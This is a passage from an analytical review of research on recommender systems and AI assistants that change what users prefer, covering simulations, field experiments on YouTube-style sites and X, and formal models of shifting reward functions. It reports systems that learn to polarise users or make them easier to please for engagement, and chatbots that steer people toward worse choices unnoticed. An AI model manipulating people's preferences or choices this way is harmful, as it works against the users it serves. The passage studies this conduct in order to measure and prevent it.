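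*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes two feedback loops. In a model feedback loop, a system learns from data produced by its own earlier selections. In an individual feedback loop, users change their preferences in response to the system's recommendations. Both loops can run at once and strengthen each other. Either can produce the same record of plays, so researchers need experiments on real users to find out whether tastes have changed.

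Researchers have simulated the loop under various assumptions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models users who sometimes follow the recommender and sometimes choose independently from items they already know about. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) imitates an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on customers' purchases. In that simulation, the loop made each customer's purchases more varied, but with most of the recommenders it also concentrated overall demand on fewer items. Both can happen at once. If a gardener and a cook who used to buy only books on their own subjects start buying the same three bestsellers, each buys a wider range of books while the shop's sales become more concentrated. So a loop can influence what people choose without narrowing each person's choices.

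### Side effects and incentives

Every recommender that affects its users will change some of them by accident. A recommender has an influence incentive when changing users is part of the best strategy for its training objective.

Suppose an app offers a viewer one video a day for ten days. At first, she plays 60% of the gardening videos it offers and 50% of the conspiracy videos. After three days of conspiracy videos, she would play 90% of the conspiracy videos.

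- If it always offers gardening, it can expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 plays.
- If it always offers conspiracies, it can expect 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8 plays.

A myopic recommender, which aims only for the next play, offers gardening every day because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A long-horizon recommender, which aims for the ten-day total, gets more plays by offering conspiracies. If its training rewards whichever sequences produced the most plays, it can learn to do this by trial and error, without a theory of psychology or any intention to manipulate anybody.

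Myopia removes the incentive to change the viewer's taste, but it doesn't make the influence harmless. If she had started out playing 65% of conspiracy videos, the myopic recommender would have offered them from the first day, and her taste would have shifted just the same, as a side effect. The weighted sums that rank many feeds are myopic in this sense, since each probability concerns what a person will do with the item in front of her.

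In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) explain why a recommender can exploit people's opinions without observing them. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so hidden interests affect later clicks. Reading articles can also change a person's interests, so today's recommendation can affect next month's clicks by changing those interests. An algorithm rewarded for next month's clicks can learn to use this effect even if its data contain nothing about interests.

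In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation of political content, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently used its early recommendations to polarise the simulated users, who then clicked more reliably. They report that large platforms, including Facebook, had already begun to use reinforcement learning.

An incentive to change people can also arise outside the algorithm. Suppose a company tries twenty myopic recommenders and keeps the one whose users are most active six months later. None of the twenty has this incentive, but the company's selection procedure creates it by favouring whichever recommender happened to turn people into heavier users. Checking how the recommenders were trained would not reveal this incentive.

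### A simulation of preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration of recommender systems' incentive to change users' preferences, and of a way to counter it. The study used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly.

Tastes and items are both points on a circle. How much a user gets out of an item depends on the angle between the item and her taste. A perfect match counts as 1, an item at right angles as 0 and one on the opposite side as −1. Carroll and colleagues call this quantity engagement. At each step the recommender selects one of six kinds of feed, and the user picks an item from it according to the rule

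P(item) ∝ (item's share of the feed) × e^(β × engagement)

The number β describes how consistently she picks what suits her. It depends on where her taste lies on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If a perfect match and its opposite are equally common, she is about 7 times as likely to choose the match when her taste is at 80°, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when it is at 270°. Users with tastes near 270° are therefore much easier to please reliably.

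The simulated users' tastes, which all start near 130°, also change. Each user expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in her present one, and she tends to drift towards tastes that would let her enjoy such feeds. Her present taste has a 90% weight against this pull.

The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one by the same method. The long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes far from where they began and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. When a recommender showed items at random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak.

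To decide which shifts were worrying, Carroll and colleagues proposed comparing them with "safe shifts", changes that a designer has some reason to trust. They used two rough versions. In one, the user keeps her original taste. In the other, she develops the taste she would have had with the random feed, which stands in for life without a recommender. They scored the items each user chose by her current taste and by both of these alternatives, then trained new recommenders to maximise the sum of the three scores. This in effect penalises a recommender for moving people away from the safe shifts.

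| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the user's current taste (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| her original taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| her taste after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The first row measures how much users get of what they want at the time, which is the measure a simple version of the preference standard would use. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores highest of the four. But judged by the preferences its users had at the start, the items they choose are worth nothing on balance, which illustrates the moving-target problem.

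The combined score reverses the ranking, with 9.69 for the myopic recommender and 6.33 for the long-horizon one. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender reaches 16.05. Because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the same three terms that make up the combined score, this result shows only that the training worked. Whether the three terms deserve equal weight depends on how one chooses between a person's earlier and later preferences.

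The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was lower than even the ordinary myopic recommender's. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company paid by the click.

Users' tastes can't be observed directly on a real platform, so the researchers also trained a neural network to estimate them from past feeds and choices. They then trained recommenders against the network's predictions. The recommender trained with the penalty had a true combined score of 15.52, and the one trained without it scored 3.36. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the second score at 7.17, so an auditor relying on them would have picked the better recommender while badly underestimating the worse one's harm to users.

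Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to shift users' tastes and would act on it. They placed a region on the circle where users are easier to please, and made tastes flexible enough to reach it. They say that not all real settings will have this property. The simulation shows that ordinary training can discover such an opportunity when one exists, but it provides no estimate of how often one exists in actual feeds.

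The safe shifts are open to question too. A random feed is an odd way to model life without a recommender, since friends, critics and bookshops would still influence people. Both versions of the safe shifts also penalise good changes. If a recommender introduces a man to opera and he comes to love it, both penalise the recommender, because his new taste differs from his original taste and from the taste he would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they think it is safer to flag a harmless shift than to miss a harmful one.

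Another drawback of holding people to their original tastes is that preferences also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether AI assistants keep up with such changes over months of conversation. A user might say that she loves late concerts and later mention a new baby, without saying that her evenings have changed. All 25 models in the test chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Such an assistant fails to give people what they now want, even though it isn't manipulating them. A designer who penalises every departure from a user's original tastes risks building the same mistake into a recommender.

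Carroll and colleagues' users are also unusually passive, since they have to pick something from every feed and can't decide to resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to recommenders that draw on a person's social network. Both cite surveys in which users report adjusting what they consume for strategic reasons. Both also assume that a person's opinions tend to return to a baseline once the influence stops, so that cutting down on recommended content would undo some of the shift. But this defence works only if users notice that their preferences are changing. That may be hard when the change is gradual, because it could seem to them that the recommendations are just getting better.

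## What experiments show about recommenders changing preferences

In a simulation, the programmer chooses how users' tastes change. To learn how recommendations affect real people, researchers give them different recommendations and compare what they then do, think or say. The results are easy to misread because some experiments measure beliefs or choices and others measure preferences or attitudes.

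Suppose a streaming service starts recommending Korean thrillers to a man who has never seen one. If he comes to expect to enjoy one, his beliefs have changed. If he watches one, the service has influenced a choice. His preferences have changed only if he now likes thrillers more, compared with other films, than he did before. Political experiments usually measure attitudes, meaning how favourably people view a policy, person or party. An attitude is often close to a preference, since someone who favours a higher minimum wage generally wants one. But people's political attitudes tell us little about what they want to watch.

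### Ratings that drift towards the system's prediction

In an early series of laboratory experiments, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a recommender can influence how much people say they liked something. Participants watched television programmes and rated them immediately afterwards. They had also seen a recommender's rating, and their own ratings moved towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the recommender's rating. It also depended on how reliable the viewers thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating the last number they had seen.

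These ratings are stated preferences about something the person has just experienced. A higher rating may mean that she enjoyed the programme more, or that she was torn between three stars and four and took the system's four as a hint. A rating given straight after the programme can't show whether she would choose a similar one the following week. Later work in the same line, which ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* summarises, found that recommendations also influence how much people are willing to pay for an item. That makes it less likely that anchoring affects only how people fill in rating scales.

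Anchoring is a problem for the recommender whether or not it changes anyone's enjoyment. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that the distorted ratings go back into the system as data. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but gives it 3.5 after seeing the system's prediction of 4.5. The system then records an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, and overestimates how much she likes such programmes.

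### Recommending films that people had not seen

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) analysed the behaviour of 1,006 users in a longer experiment, which ran on the film site MovieLens for six months in 2021. MovieLens predicts how users will rate films, but it doesn't show the films or sell anything, so it has no commercial reason to promote one film over another.

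For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list three at a time. From each three, they randomly picked one film that the site could recommend, one that could appear only in a survey, and one control film left out of both. The groups therefore suited the user's taste equally well. The survey-only films show the effect of just bringing a film to someone's attention.

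Among films shown to users and their matched counterparts, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the recommendable films. On a looser count, which treats any rating a user entered as evidence of viewing, the figures were 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%. On both counts, recommendation clearly affected choices, though users left the great majority of the films unwatched.

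In the surveys, users said what rating they expected to give a film and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation changed neither answer, but it did have an effect when the user had been unsure. At the highest level of uncertainty, the researchers' estimates imply that a recommendation made users more certain by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and moved their expected rating about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction.

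Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by giving people information, but the belief changes they measured are too small to explain the extra viewing. In their data, viewing was about 1 percentage point higher when the expected rating was one star higher, and about 3 points lower when uncertainty was at its highest level rather than its lowest. At those rates, the belief changes would add roughly 0.1 points to viewing, whereas recommendation added 1.8 on the stricter count.

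Part of the gap may arise because users convinced by a recommendation would often have watched the film already, so the researchers could no longer ask what they expected of it. Recommended films also appeared on the home page, one click from a trailer, while the survey showed only a title and a poster. Recommendation raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, so some of the effect may be due to convenience and repeated exposure. A newer version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still finds that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

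These results could occur without any change in taste. The researchers' model treats how much a user would like a film as fixed and assumes she gradually learns it. They found that watching a film made people more certain how much they would like similar films. A user might therefore keep picking thrillers because she knows what she will get, without liking them any more than before.

### Slanted video recommendations

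*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of controlled experiments on how recommenders affect political attitudes. Its four studies had 8,883 American participants, who used a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three studies, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a video on that issue, then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, and participants answered the questions again immediately afterwards.

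The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two recommenders. The balanced recommender always offered two videos from each side of the issue. The slanted recommender offered three that agreed with the video the person had just watched and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side.

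The main outcome was an attitude score from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. In most comparisons, the slanted recommender had no detectable effect on this score. The two exceptions came from the third study, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The average score would shift by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

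The recommenders had a larger effect on what people chose. With the slanted recommender, liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives picked them 12 points less often. Liu and colleagues note that someone choosing at random would show a shift of about 12 points, so these changes aren't necessarily a sign that one-sided recommendations give people more one-sided tastes.

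That figure follows from the menus. After a liberal opening video, three of the four recommendations are liberal, so a random chooser picks a liberal one 75% of the time. If she picks a conservative one, the next menu leans conservative. Her chance of choosing a liberal video is 62.5% at the second choice, about 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender. The conservatives' choices shifted by as much as the menus alone would shift them, and the liberals' by half as much.

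The treatment was mild. Over four choices, a shift of 12 points amounts to about half a video, and a shift of 6 points to a quarter. The first three studies therefore tested whether replacing, on average, half a video or less with content from the other side changes people's minds about gun control or wages, and it would be surprising if it changed them much.

In the fourth study, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage and could not choose what came next. Some sequences became steadily more extreme, while others stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to attitudes, which counts against the idea of a "rabbit hole" that gradually radicalises people, at least within one sitting. Moderates' attitudes did depend on whether they watched a liberal or a conservative sequence, so videos could persuade people under these conditions.

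### Seven weeks on X's feed

A longer experiment on a real platform did find changes in political attitudes. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, with posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the analysis had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in either direction.

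| Outcome at the end | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched to the algorithm | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities in line with Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
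| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none of those between the last two are. Switching to the algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, while switching away from it had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other).

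Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and the chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a person follows. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. If long-standing users of the algorithm had begun following such accounts years earlier, switching it off would not have removed those accounts from their feeds.

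Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Chronological users had deliberately changed X's default setting, and they were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not rule out others, such as a stronger wish to be in control. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but with only about 1,200 chronological users, the researchers could not reliably tell who had changed.

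The rows of the table measure different things. A person's ranking of political problems is a preference about what the government should deal with first. Views on Trump and Zelensky are attitudes that probably depend in part on beliefs about what the two men did, so users may have changed their views after reading new claims, true or false. Following an account is a choice, though unlike a click it continues to affect what a person sees.

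### Assistants that recommend products

Conversational assistants have produced larger effects on choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants in an online experiment choose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so a well-informed investor had no reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

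A shift of almost 30 points is far larger than anything in the X experiment, but it is no evidence that anyone's preferences changed. The participants presumably wanted a better return throughout, and the chatbot only led them to a worse way to get one.

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that an assistant could steer people's choices without their noticing, which would leave them no chance to resist.

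### Why some experiments find changes and others do not

The difference between the YouTube and X results may not be due to time alone, even though one experiment lasted 23 minutes and the other seven weeks, because short exposures can change attitudes. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal that published theirs and found that the median exposure to persuasive material was 101 seconds. Those experiments generally compared people who saw a message with people who didn't, whereas the YouTube studies compared two mixtures of messages and let people choose which ones to watch. A real feed could have a larger effect than a single session because small differences in the mixture add up and people can subscribe to or follow what they find.

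People also hold some of these attitudes more firmly than others. Americans have argued about gun control for decades, and many have identified with one party for most of their lives. By contrast, the investigations into Trump were in the news during the X experiment, and people were still making up their minds about them. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

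Switching a feed algorithm on can also affect people differently from switching it off. In a large experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This did not detectably change users' political attitudes, which matches what happened on X when people switched the algorithm off. Many people took the Meta result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect, but the experiment didn't test what happens when people who have never used an algorithmic feed start using one.

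The content of the feed also matters. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for both Democrats and Republicans, so its effects on individuals could add up to a shift in the average. An algorithm that pushed liberals to the left and conservatives to the right might move many individuals but leave the average unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an independent experiment on X that moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds. This changed affective polarisation, whereas the choice between X's own two feeds had not.

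The positive and negative findings also differ less in size than they seem to. If scores on the YouTube studies' attitude scale had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is only a guess, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X would equal 0.03 on that scale. The YouTube studies could reliably detect an effect of that size, and the third found a shift of 0.03 among conservatives. The studies rule out rapid mass conversion but are compatible with a change as small as the one on X.

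### Why a record of clicks cannot settle the matter

Platforms hold years of data about what people watched, but they can't measure changes in taste from that data without experiments. As with the listener whose list happened to favour true crime, what someone watches depends on both her taste and the options she is shown.

Suppose a woman picks from a mixture of comedies and thrillers. Let s be the share of her menu made up of thrillers, and let t be how many times as likely she is to pick any given thriller as any given comedy. Then

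share of thrillers in her viewing = (s × t) / (s × t + 1 − s)

In January half of her menu is thrillers and she likes both kinds equally, so s = 0.5 and t = 1. Half of what she watches is thrillers. By June thrillers make up 75% of what she watches. She may have come to like them more, with t = 3 and the same menu. Or her taste may not have changed, and the recommender now fills 75% of her menu with thrillers. Her viewing record would be the same in both cases.

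A company that also stored every menu could calculate t, but t can rise for reasons other than taste. The recommender may have become better at finding good thrillers, or may have moved them to the top of the screen. She may also have learned which thrillers suit her, as users of MovieLens seem to do. Clicks and ratings don't record what people expected of a film, so to separate beliefs from tastes, researchers need to ask people before they watch it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for collecting these answers.

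Even a genuine change in a user's taste might have nothing to do with the recommender. She might have a new boyfriend who loves thrillers, and the recommender might be showing her more of them because it has detected the change. To blame the recommender, we would need to know what she would have come to like with a different one. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how another recommender would have performed. But Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, point out that it cannot correctly evaluate items that a user never saw. If nobody ever offered her documentaries, her record can't show whether she would have grown to love them.

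Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Franklin and colleagues cite, also give a formal counterpart to Sen's doubt about inferring preferences from choices. They show that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it. If a woman stays up later and later watching thrillers, she may have come to like them more, or her self-control may have weakened. More data of the same kind won't settle which, because either explanation can account for all of it. To tell them apart, an analyst has to assume something about what counts as choosing well.

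Some researchers send automated accounts through a recommender so that human tastes don't affect the results. One such study of YouTube found that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably "consume less radical content" than they typically do, as its co-author Manoel Ribeiro put it. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) describes this as further evidence against the idea that algorithms cause political dysfunction. The finding suggests that YouTube's recommendations were not the main thing keeping people on radical channels. But a bot has no tastes to change, so the study can't show whether earlier recommendations helped give those viewers their taste for radical videos.

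A better test is to give people different recommendations for a while and then offer everyone the same menu. Any average difference in what they choose must then come from something that has changed in them. In part of the YouTube experiment, moderates started with either a liberal or a conservative video, and those with the balanced recommender always had two videos from each side to choose from. Their opening video made no detectable difference to which side's videos they picked. It made a large difference under the slanted recommender, where it also determined the menu. This is good evidence that the menu was responsible, though only for the effect of one video on the next few minutes. A test of whether a music app changes people's taste would have to vary their recommendations for months before offering them the same songs. It would also have to ask what they knew about the songs, to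 distinguish familiarity from liking.

### How far preferences move

The experiments support a version of the moving-target problem for recommenders evaluated by clicks, even when users' tastes don't change. Such a system measures revealed preferences, which it can alter just by changing the options it shows. Displayed ratings create a similar problem for stated preferences.

The evidence that recommenders change what people fundamentally want is weaker. The clearest sign is the shift in political priorities on X, about 5 percentage points over seven weeks. Changes of that size leave most people's earlier preferences usable as a standard, at least over a few weeks. A designer who asks users in March what they want from a news feed can still usefully judge the April feed by their answers. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's objection does not require preferences to change quickly or often, but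 anyone extending it to feeds should not assume that they do.

A small average effect can come from large changes in a few people. When the share of people who regard the investigations into Trump as unacceptable rises by 5.5 percentage points, at least one person in about eighteen holds a different view from the one they would otherwise have held. Their old and new preferences conflict, even if everyone else's agree. On a platform with a million users like those in the experiment, at least 55,000 people would be in this position.

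Turning a recommender off also may not reveal what a person wanted before it influenced her. In models of reactive users, opinions drift back once the recommender is off, but when people switched X's algorithm off for seven weeks, their opinions did not. This is not a clean test, since people still followed the accounts they had picked up, and the algorithm may never have changed their opinions in the first place. Still, the result suggests that a designer who wants to use people's original preferences should record them before the recommender starts work.

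The experiments do not rule out the danger that Carroll and colleagues simulated in 2022, in which a recommender gains by making its users easier to please. To test for it, researchers would have to compare a recommender rewarded for the next click with one rewarded for activity months later, and track the tastes of both groups of users. The X experiment compared an algorithm with a chronological list, and the YouTube experiment compared two fixed mixtures of videos, so neither shows how far a system would change people if doing so were part of its best strategy.

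## Which preferences count when they change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Both requests express a preference, and the assistant can't satisfy one without frustrating the other, so the rule "satisfy the user's preferences" doesn't settle which one it should follow.

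Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, then consider a harder version of the example, in which the company has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's long-run satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The moving-target problem recurs because this outcome is a success judged by her final preferences but manipulation judged by her initial ones.

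### A decision process in which preferences can change

Engineers often describe a system that makes repeated choices as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function is assumed never to change, which is false for Alice.

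Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process replaces the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ, with one for each condition θ that the person can be in. The rule for what happens next now covers the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from condition θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. One action can therefore change both what happens and how the person judges it.

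The score for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ need not be the person's condition at the time of the step. In January, for example, Alice can have a view about what she should eat in June. To say which policy is best, somebody has to decide which θ to use for each step. This decision doesn't affect the answer if the same policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

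Whoever writes a reward function has to decide whether to score the burger by Alice's preferences in January or in June. This is true even if a single function covers everything and treats her preferences as part of the state of the world. Considering a longer period doesn't settle the choice either. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes work that measures satisfaction over whole sequences of interactions, but this still leaves open whether to measure the earlier or later self's satisfaction when a person changes along the way.

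The condition θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates a step, including her beliefs and moods. The model therefore treats a new taste and new information alike. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate the two.

### When it pays to convert Bob

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his original state or returns him to it. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

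| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Before Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he would not want to be shown them even if he later came to believe them. After he is converted, he would want to be shown them even if he later stopped believing.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first conspiracy video reaches original Bob and costs 100. Every later one reaches converted Bob and gains 100. Over H steps, the totals are

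always showing conspiracies: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

always doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and recommending conspiracies scores 0. Over three steps, recommending conspiracies scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he objects at the start.

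The three-step case comes out differently if one version of Bob scores every step.

| Total over three steps, scored by | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob | −300 | 300 |

A defender of step-by-step scoring could accept the result. If the numbers are right, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his early distress, and converting him does him good. But this assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Original Bob might object that he gave −100 to one unpleasant video, and would have given −1,000 had he known it would lead to a lasting conversion. But if he may revise his score strategically, so may converted Bob, and neither has a reason to stop revising.

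Step-by-step scoring can even override a preference that never changes. In a story based on another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an app can send a woman alarming alerts that leave her keyed up the next day. When calm, she scores a day at 5 without an alert and 0 with one. When keyed up, she scores both kinds of day 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. In both moods she would rather not have the alert. If she starts calm, three days without alerts total 15 points, while alerts on the first two days and none on the third total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The highest-scoring policy therefore sends the alerts, because they keep her in the mood in which she gives higher scores.

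### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Besides Bob, they use three examples that help to tell them apart:

- Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant could motivate him to write. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.
- A reader gets more out of a misleading headline than an ordinary news story the first time, but then loses trust in the recommendations and gets less out of all of them.
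- Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After a workout she has more energy and wants it to nudge her, even at times when she is tired.

The table gives the best policy under each objective.

| Objective | Whose preferences score a step | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Convert | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
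| Final | The person's at the end | Convert | Push to write until the last step | News | Nudge |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push to write | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leave alone | Push to write | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Constrained | The person's at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
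| Myopic | The person's now, with no regard to later steps | Leave alone | Push to write | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous | Every set the person could reach must accept the system over inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

The real-time objective, which converts Bob, is based on the idea that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

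The final objective relies on hindsight, because people often understand their lives better looking back. But it gives a system even more reason to change what they want. Converting Bob is worthwhile after a single step, because the converted Bob scores it at 100. Derek's best plan under this objective is perverse, since the assistant keeps him writing, which he hates, until the last step. When he stops, his old ambition returns and he approves of his miserable years as a poet.

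If everything is scored by a person's initial preferences, the system gains nothing by changing what the person wants. This seems safer, but if Bob is already a believer when the company first asks what he wants, the system will keep showing him conspiracies and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Asking him again later may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer. The system can also satisfy an initial preference in a way that destroys it, as when Derek becomes a poet and no longer wants to be one. The reader's disillusionment never affects the score, because her initial, trusting self would have enjoyed every one of those headlines.

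The natural-shift objective allows for the ways a person would have changed anyway. One of the safe shifts in the earlier simulation of users' tastes was based on the same idea. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracies on his own, the system no longer has a reason to prevent that change. But the objective doesn't reward helping someone develop further than she would have alone. It also fails Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the objective still scores outcomes by his ambitious preferences.

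The constrained objective forbids the system from making any change to how preferences develop. A language app would break this rule if it led its pupils to love Spanish poetry. In all four examples, a system that follows the rule produces the same result as having no system, which is safe but leaves no reason to build one.

Under the privileged objective, a designer chooses which preferences count, perhaps those the person would have if she were calm and fully informed. This works if the designer chooses the right preferences, but how to identify them was the original problem. Even well-chosen preferences may be lost as the system tries to satisfy them, as happens with Derek's ambition.

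The rule of unanimity is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction

for every θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one θ without making it worse for another. This rule does allow some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

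Agreement of this kind will be rare, and the rule gives a veto to versions of people who may never exist. Suppose a video service wants to offer Bob a documentary about how vaccines work, which he would enjoy. If the service could turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate the documentary, that version of Bob can block it. The more ways a system has to change people, the more vetoes it faces, including some from versions of them that only manipulation could produce. It's also unclear what inaction means for a feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

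All these examples are tiny. They prove that each objective can fail, but they can't show how often such cases would occur in a real recommender.

### Why neither long nor short horizons solve the problem

Bob is safe from the real-time objective if the system plans only one or two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon can remove this protection. Their theorem covers processes with a finite number of states and no randomness, in which the person has two possible sets of preferences, one action switches her from the first to the second, and she can never switch back. If some policy earns a higher average real-time score per step after the switch than any policy could earn without it, then every best policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

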